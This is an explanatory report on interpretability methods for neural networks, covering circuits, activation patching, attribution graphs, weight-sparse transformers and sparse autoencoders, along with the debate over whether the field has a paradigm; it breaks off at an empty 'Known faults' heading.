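# Rival approaches to AI interpretability and how companies choose among them

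## What interpretability studies and where its approaches disagree

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

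Anyone who has a network's weights can record every number it computes, repeat a run exactly, and change any number partway through to see what happens. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean. Some researchers trace the connections between the network's parts. Others train a second network to sort the numbers into readable pieces, train a language model to describe them in words, or have an AI agent run the whole investigation. AI developers and the companies that sell interpretability have to decide which of these approaches to pay for before anyone knows which will work best.

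### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Suppose a transformer receives the text "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" and has to predict what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, we can treat each of the seven words as one token. The transformer then replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand, that was fixed for that token during training. These lists are the starting state of the residual stream, which is the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

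A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so it can carry information from "Golden" and "Gate" to "Bridge". The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), contains thousands of neurons and transforms each position separately. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number in the stream by its own weight, sums the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. If x is the stream at one position and w is the neuron's list of input weights, the neuron computes a = max(0, w · x). It then adds a × v to the stream, where v is a second list of weights. The number a is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input.

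Large models repeat this over dozens of layers. At some point the stream at "Bridge" may start to carry the information that the text is about a particular landmark in California, and a later attention step may copy that information to the position of "San". After the last layer, the model turns the list at "San" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Francisco" should get a much higher probability than "Diego".

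The arithmetic in this account is certain, but the part about landmarks is a guess. The network might instead have learned that "Francisco" tends to follow when "Golden Gate" and "San" appear close together, without representing landmarks at all. Interpretability researchers try to distinguish between such explanations.

### Features, and ways to test for them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction among its activations. A direction here is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. Each activation is multiplied by its weight, and the total measures how strongly the feature is present. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata gives the example of a feature whose value is high when the text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge.

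Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images (*Zoom In*, 2020). Many neurons seemed to have one meaning, such as those that detect curves at a certain angle, but one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They checked whether this neuron was detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, and concluded that it was not. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

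Olah and colleagues suspected that this happens because the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which they named superposition. In their example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars. High-dimensional spaces have room for many overlapping features, but some researchers doubt that superposition explains as much as its proponents think.

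Researchers can test whether a network represents a chosen property by training a probe, a simple classifier or other predictor that takes the network's activations as input. De Sabbata describes a probe that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations a language model computes when it processes the place's name. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because probes pick up correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues warn.

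In a causal intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the network runs and observes the effect on the output. For example, the researcher might erase the Golden Gate direction at "Bridge" and check whether "Francisco" is still the model's top prediction. Steering is an intervention used for control, in which someone adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. With the Golden Gate direction added, a model asked for a dinner recipe might suggest sourdough and mention San Francisco Bay.

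### Four questions on which the approaches differ

Researchers disagree about which units to study. Candidates include neurons, directions found by a learning procedure, the weights themselves, and the whole list of activations taken together. The choice depends on where researchers start. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which breaks the network into components and then investigates what each one does, from concept-based work, which starts with a human concept and looks for components that match it. Probes are a concept-based method. The main argument for reverse engineering is that networks may rely on concepts nobody would think to look for. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterward, and probing for "carrying the one" would have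 revealed nothing of interest.

The approaches also differ in whether they train a second model to find the units. Neurons are already part of the network and need no extra training to identify, but many of them are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and these entries are often easier to interpret. But the researcher is then studying an approximation, and some of what it shows may come from the second network's training rather than from the original model.

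Approaches also differ in who or what does the interpreting. A person can read the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and write down what they have in common. This is impractical for millions of units, but language models can write the labels instead. A more radical approach is to let an AI agent choose the experiments too. Each of these steps saves human labour but adds another system whose mistakes someone has to catch.

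The hardest disagreement is over what counts as success. In 2020 Olah and colleagues already saw researchers divided on this. Those with a background in deep learning wanted benchmarks, those from human-computer interaction wanted user trials, and Olah's own team preferred the standard of natural science, that claims about a network must be falsifiable. Under this standard, someone who understands a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that together produce a behaviour, should be able to predict what changes after an edit to its weights. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn warn about numerical scores, because a team can measure something carefully and still have no evidence that it tracks the property of interest. In their own work on dictionaries, summary statistics made a variation of the training method look promising until someone inspected the features one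 by one.

More practical researchers want a method to do something useful and to outperform a baseline, the simplest method that could do the same job. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that attacks this view, argues that interpretability methods carry overhead that black-box methods don't, so the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline rather than whatever produced understanding. This is a fair description of the incentive, but a method can at least fail a comparison with a baseline. Researchers who reject such comparisons need to offer another test that a wrong explanation would fail, and falsifiable predictions about edits are the best candidate so far.

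The table lists the main approaches and their usual answers. A transcoder, listed in the first row, is a sparse second network trained to reproduce what a layer computes, so that it can replace that layer.

| Approach | Units studied | Second model trained? | Who interprets | Usual sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Connected features or neurons | Not in the early work; now often a transcoder | Mostly people | Interventions have the predicted effect |
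| Sparse dictionaries | Learned directions in activations | Yes, usually a sparse autoencoder | People, or a language model that writes labels | Accurate reconstruction, readable entries, use on tasks |
| Neurons and weights | Single neurons, or components of the weights | No, though splitting up the weights takes an optimisation of its own | People or a language model | Few parts explain the behaviour; edits work as predicted |
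| Activation readers | Whole lists of activations | Yes, a language model that answers questions about them | The trained reader | Correct answers where the truth is known |
| Investigator agents | Whatever the agent's tools expose | Not necessarily | An AI agent | Finding a behaviour that someone planted |

The approaches in these rows can be combined. Researchers draw circuits whose nodes are dictionary entries, use language models to label neurons, and give agents any of the other methods as tools. A company that funds agents may therefore still depend on a dictionary that someone else built.

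### Whether the field has a paradigm

Researchers often sum up this disagreement by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, and Wray distinguishes three meanings in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The narrowest is an exemplar, a solved problem that a community uses as a template. For example, Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse, and astronomers then adapted his solution to other planets, moons and comets, which took some ingenuity each time. Kuhn also used the word for a whole theory, such as Newton's, and most broadly for the theory, values and goals that guide scientists' daily work, which he later called a "disciplinary matrix".

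The exemplar is central to Kuhn's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers use it to find new puzzles, work out ways of solving them, and judge proposed solutions. Before a field has an exemplar, competing schools use different procedures and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. In the "normal science" that follows, researchers solve puzzles and set aside anomalies, which are results that do not fit. If troublesome anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old. Kuhn held that no rule settles how much weight each puzzle deserves, so reasonable scientists can back competing paradigms during a crisis.

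In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought that Kuhn's description of a field without a paradigm fitted interpretability uncomfortably well, because researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate results. Olah and Jermyn later repeated this judgement and added that even the usefulness of "features" was open to debate.

In *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, Tan (2024) assessed three candidate paradigms for mechanistic interpretability ("mech interp"), the part of the field that studies how networks compute their outputs. On Tan's reading of Kuhn, a good paradigm is well supported, applies widely, and gives later work something to build on. Tan scored each candidate out of five on these three criteria. A mathematical description of the transformer that Anthropic published in 2021, which splits the network's computation into many nearly linear paths, scored 4.5,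 5 and 5. Tan considered it an excellent paradigm but at the wrong level, like a full account of an organism's chemistry for someone who wants to know whether the organism has goals.

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent properties as directions, got 3, 2 and 2. Tan complains that it predicts too little. When a search for a direction fails, the cause may be a poor dataset, an unsuitable model, or a property that the network represents in another form, and the hypothesis gives no way to tell which. Superposition got 3, 4 and 5. It got the 3 because the evidence did not rule out rival explanations. Tan wrote the post quickly and called it unpolished, so the exact marks matter less than the reasons for them.

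Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, answers the general charge by arguing that mechanistic interpretability took its paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of thinking as the activity of networks of simple units. The idea that networks represent things, and spread those representations over many neurons, comes from these fields, as do the methods. Neuroscientists learned what a cell in the visual system does by looking for the stimuli that excite it most. They also burned or cooled brain tissue to see which abilities suffered, much as interpretability researchers now erase activations. The standard for a publishable result carried over too. Interpretability researchers reported a neuron for Donald Trump, much as neuroscientists had reported a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston.

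Within this inherited paradigm Sharkey sees smaller cycles, or "waves". From about 2012 to 2021 researchers tried to show that networks contain any readable structure, and they ran into polysemantic neurons. From 2022 they addressed this problem with the idea of superposition and with sparse dictionaries. That work has since produced its own anomalies. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, small dictionaries miss features while larger ones split them into pieces, and results on practical tasks are mixed. Sharkey dates the resulting crisis to 2025 and suggests that parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, might resolve it. Sharkey, whose team develops the method, acknowledged in the post that it had not yet been shown to work at scale.

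Adam Shai replied that parameter decomposition looks much like the wave it is meant to replace, with parameters in place of activations. Another reader, commenting on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, asked why the field ignores the wider literature on explainable machine learning, and cited a well-known neuroscience paper about a microprocessor. Tan uses the same example. Engineers understand a microprocessor completely, yet the kind of lesion experiments neuroscientists perform on brains fail to reveal how it is organised. If the methods interpretability inherited from neuroscience fail on a system that is already understood, inheriting them has drawbacks as well as benefits. Sharkey partly agrees, and calls the inheritance unfortunate because computational neuroscience itself has not progressed very far.

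The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharkey concedes that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic is a subjective question, and that it could well count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. When Shai asked what anyone should do differently depending on the answer, Sharkey was not sure that anything follows. Sharkey has a good case in Kuhn's broad sense of a paradigm, since most of the field shares concepts and experimental habits. Tan's side looks stronger in the narrow sense of a paradigm as an exemplar, because an exemplar is supposed to settle how to judge the next solution and interpretability researchers have not settled that.

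### What "paying off" can mean

Without a common standard, whether an approach succeeds depends on what someone wants from it. One possible goal is scientific understanding. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network's decision-making, which is to know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They also hope to learn about the world from networks that outperform human tools, for example by studying a model that predicts protein structures to learn how proteins fold. The work on modular addition produced scientific understanding but has no obvious commercial use.

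Researchers also pursue interpretability for safety. They aim to notice when a model's internal activity points to dangerous behaviour, to change that activity, or to predict what the model will do in untested situations. By this standard, a probe that takes little compute and reliably flags harmful requests would be a success even if it taught nobody how the model works. An elegant explanation of a harmless behaviour would count only if its method also worked on harmful ones.

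The last goal is revenue. A company may sell interpretability as a tool or a service, or use it to improve the models it sells. The product then has to be worth more to the buyer than its price, and the buyer may care little whether the explanation behind it is complete. The same probe might earn money as a monitoring product, so it is easy to mistake commercial success for evidence about safety, or for evidence that the science is right.

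## Tracing circuits through a network

Research on circuits began with three claims that Olah and colleagues made in 2020: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called the claims speculative, but they had a detailed example in the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1. The weights connecting a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to one of these neurons form a small grid, with the strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. The neuron therefore responds most when short pieces of curve line up in the right places. To test this explanation, the team set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

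In a language model, circuits also run through the attention layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for such a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

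GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head separately computes how much information to take from each earlier position. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for the model's performance on this task. Some of them detect that "John" has already appeared. Others pass this signal to the final position, where it turns attention away from "John". A few "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

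The proposed circuit failed the hardest tests of completeness that Wang and colleagues set for it. When they disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. GPT-2 small also failed the task when they disabled every MLP layer after the first, although the circuit contains only attention heads.

### Activation patching

To find heads like these, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The two prompts have the same grammar and both ask for a location, so any difference between the runs comes from the landmark. We can treat the Colosseum prompt as the clean input and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one. The procedure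 then has four steps, here with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Subtract the score for "Paris" from the score for "Rome". Suppose the result is 3.0.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. "Paris" is now ahead, and the difference is −1.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the clean run, such as the output of one MLP layer at the landmark's position. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual. Suppose the difference is now 2.0.
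4. Calculate how much of the gap between the first two runs the swap has closed.

The usual formula for the last step is:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

Swapping this one activation restored 75% of the clean behaviour. A recovery of 0% means the swap had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the behaviour. The researcher repeats the third step for every layer and position of interest. The recoveries need not add up to 100%. An activation late in the network already contains the results of earlier computations, so two activations on the same path can each recover 75%.

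The score difference can be misleading. If a swap only damages the model so that it no longer prefers either city, the difference is 0 and the formula gives a recovery of 0.25, even though the swap transferred no information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking each answer's score separately.

The direction of the swap matters too. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether they are necessary for it. If a circuit needs both head A and head B, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, as with backup heads, restoring A alone restores the behaviour and corrupting A alone does nothing. So when both heads are needed, a clean activation can leave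 the output unchanged even though it carries relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these techniques to non-experts, misses this case when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

Patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts that establish that the answer should be a country. The results also hold only for the kind of prompts tested.

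### Attribution graphs

Patching a head or a layer shows where information passes, but the researcher still has to work out what the information is. Patching also requires a good guess about which two prompts to compare. Attribution graphs, which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in their current form in 2025, are meant to show many steps of the computation on one prompt without such a guess. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's four stages.

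The first stage replaces the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, whose features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic used a "cross-layer" transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the estimated MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are:

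a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises feature activity as well as errors in the estimate, so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

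In an 18-layer test model, the substitute, which uses a transcoder, predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add "error nodes" to the graph, which correct the transcoder's errors on the prompt being studied. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original run. With both changes, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

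In the second stage, the researchers compute the effect of each active feature on later ones. With attention and a scaling step fixed, these effects are linear, so the effect of feature s on feature t is simply s's activation times the weight between them:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. The contributions from all sources add up to the Texas feature's total input. The graph therefore breaks down the substitute model's computation exactly, though it may not do so for the original model's.

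The third stage prunes the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A feature may affect the output through many paths, so the algorithm adds up their strengths. It first scales the connections into each node to sum to 1, then defines the strength of a path as the product of its connections. If A is the table of scaled connections, A² gives the total strength of the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and the total influence is A + A² + A³ + … . Keeping only the most influential nodes typically shrinks the graph to a tenth of its size and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%. A person then groups features that play similar roles, such as several that concern Texas.

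In the fourth stage, the researchers change the features' activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The graph contained an intermediate step about Texas: "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contained a memorised link, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

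When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, while features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain this, so it is good evidence that the intermediate step through Texas is real. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects between features before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

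Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not measure this precisely, and the cases they published are ones where the method worked.

### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a trace that reaches one stops there. This left the graph of little use for a prompt that asked Claude to write password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on text unlike their training data, and people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write such text.

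Fixing the attention patterns hides a different part of the computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it (probably because it followed "Aunt" the first time). In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. It left out how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

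*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add the explanations to the graphs. The research group OpenMOSS has since replaced both attention and the MLP layers with more interpretable parts. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, users can now generate such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

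Graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive one can be important. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default but are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph unless someone thinks to add them.

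A transcoder might reproduce every MLP output but compute it differently from the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features at the first layer, which removed this exchange. The resulting graph was easier to read, but less faithful if the exchange does happen in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the substitute, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged over further layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

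Other researchers have nonetheless built on the method. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is an open library for making and testing such graphs, and its developers have tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images and text, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses graphs to show only what differs between a base model and a version of it trained to reason. In one case study, the reasoning model wrote "Wait" as it began to reconsider an answer, and the researchers traced the word mainly to new features that promote such words.

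*DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoder graphs to image generators. Its tests included changing the colour a model gives an object by default. Features chosen with the graph changed the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than features chosen because they were active together. On one model, the graph's features still destroyed a third of the objects. Anthropic's team has also looked for uses in steering, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will change the model's behaviour.

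### Training models to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers have tried to avoid the substitute by training a model whose own circuits are simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

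To measure the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks that each require a model to choose between two continuations of a text. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a set standard while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. When sparse and ordinary "dense" models predicted general text equally accurately, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

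One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes one signal for whether a token is a quotation mark, and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The diagram of this circuit shows everything the model needs to do the task almost perfectly.

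Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because nobody had been looking for the mistake. The result in dense models also suggests that findings from sparse models may apply to ordinary ones.

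Making more of a model's weights zero, while keeping the total number of weights the same, makes it worse at predicting text. Widening the model partly makes up for this, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described scaling past this point as a challenge.

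They therefore proposed "bridges" between a sparse model and an existing dense one. A bridge converts the dense model's activations at one point into the sparse model's, and back. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can switch from one model to the other partway through and still give roughly the dense model's output. They can then change an interpretable part of the sparse model and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

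These were two hand-picked signals in a four-layer model, so the bridges are still a proposal for large models. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a large model does would take too many resources. They also hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns in them that recur in larger models.

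Sparse models have also made it practical to study individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models tested.

### Human hours and doubtful generality

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with testing taking additional time. Anthropic estimates a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words, whereas models that reason at length may write thousands. Weight-sparse models still require manual work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

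Language models can do some of this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had one describe the features in a graph and sort them into groups, for about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one. They tried it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using the open model Gemma-2-2B. In 97 cases it found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, and suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely. Its labels for arithmetic, however, were too coarse to show the known structure. They also generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had a language model select ten for people to examine. Two of the ten were interesting. Automation makes it cheaper to search for promising graphs, but someone still has to test the explanations.

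An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it is hard to know how far its explanation applies. A similar prompt may activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model uses the same mechanism.

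Researchers have also tried to read the connections between features directly from the weights, which don't depend on the prompt. This worked for adding small numbers but was difficult in general. Features that are never active together can have large weights between them, which have no effect in practice but make the connections that matter harder to find. Weight-sparse models have fewer such connections, but some nodes in their circuits also have roles outside the task studied.

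These limits matter most when researchers look for dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a significant chance that their method would miss the relevant computation, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

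## Learning a sparse dictionary of features

The transcoders behind attribution graphs are a variation on a simpler tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs a model's activations instead of imitating what a layer computes. SAEs are meant to undo superposition by separating overlapping features.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give each feature a direction of length 1 and set the directions 120 degrees apart:

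w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The simplest way to read a feature's strength from h is to project h onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. A ReLU then replaces negative values with zero.

If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, then h = (2, 0). The three projections are 2, −1 and −1, and after the ReLU the reading is (2, 0, 0), which is correct.

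If the first two features are both present at strength 2, then h = (1, 1.73). The projections are 1, 1 and −2, so the reading is (1, 1, 0), although the true strengths are (2, 2, 0). Each feature reduces the other's reading by 1, an effect called interference. If all three features are present at strength 2, their directions cancel out and h = (0, 0), so no method could distinguish this case from one in which no feature is present.

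Such errors do little harm if a model's features are rare. Shi and colleagues also consider two features stored in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each is independently present 1% of the time, they coincide and cancel out only 0.01% of the time, whereas a model that stored one feature and ignored the other would be wrong 1% of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found superposition in small networks whose output passed through a ReLU, but not in those with a linear output. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets any negative interference to zero, so that interference causes no error.

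Someone who knows the three directions can also improve on the reading (1, 1, 0) by looking for the fewest positive strengths that reproduce h exactly. The only answer with two features is (2, 2, 0). In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so an SAE has to learn them as well.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Researchers usually train an SAE as follows:

1. Collect activations. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the list of activations x at one layer for every token. Shuffle the lists, so that neighbouring tokens don't arrive together in training.
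2. Encode. Compute a strength for each dictionary entry from a list of learned weights eᵢ and a constant bᵢ. There are usually many more entries than numbers in x.

   fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

3. Keep few entries. In the original design, the penalty in step 5 pushes most of the strengths to zero.
4. Decode. Rebuild the activations by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant c.

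   x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

5. Adjust all the weights to minimise the loss, averaged over the saved activations:

   L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

6. Label the entries from the texts on which each is most active, a job that language models now mostly do.

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without making the dictionary any sparser.

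The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose one entry of length 1 points in exactly the right direction and its correct strength is 2. With λ = 0.4, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8.

Two newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths, sets the others to zero, and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE gives each entry a learned threshold and leaves any strength above it unchanged. Its penalty usually depends on the number of active entries, so an active entry adds the same penalty at strength 2 as at 0.5.

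Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who tested SAEs at Google DeepMind in 2025, reported that both designs tend to produce entries that are active on a large share of all tokens and often have no clear meaning. They point out that a penalty on the average number of active entries doesn't prevent this, since many rare entries can offset a few very frequent ones. Adding a penalty on frequent entries removed most of them but made reconstruction slightly worse.

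### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations, and many entries had one clear meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 4,096 entries, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its MLP layer provides. With one of the largest dictionaries, it kept 94.5%.

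They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of this SAE's entries responded to just one token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. This is good evidence that the richer entries from the unshuffled model reflect something the model learned, and not only patterns in the text.

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One entry was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to mentions in other languages and to images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this entry's activation at ten times its normal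 maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

Larger dictionaries gave diminishing returns. The share of dead entries, meaning those never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones. The team believed that it was still far from finding all of Claude's features, and that finding them in every layer with existing methods would take more computing power than training Claude had taken.

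### Known faults

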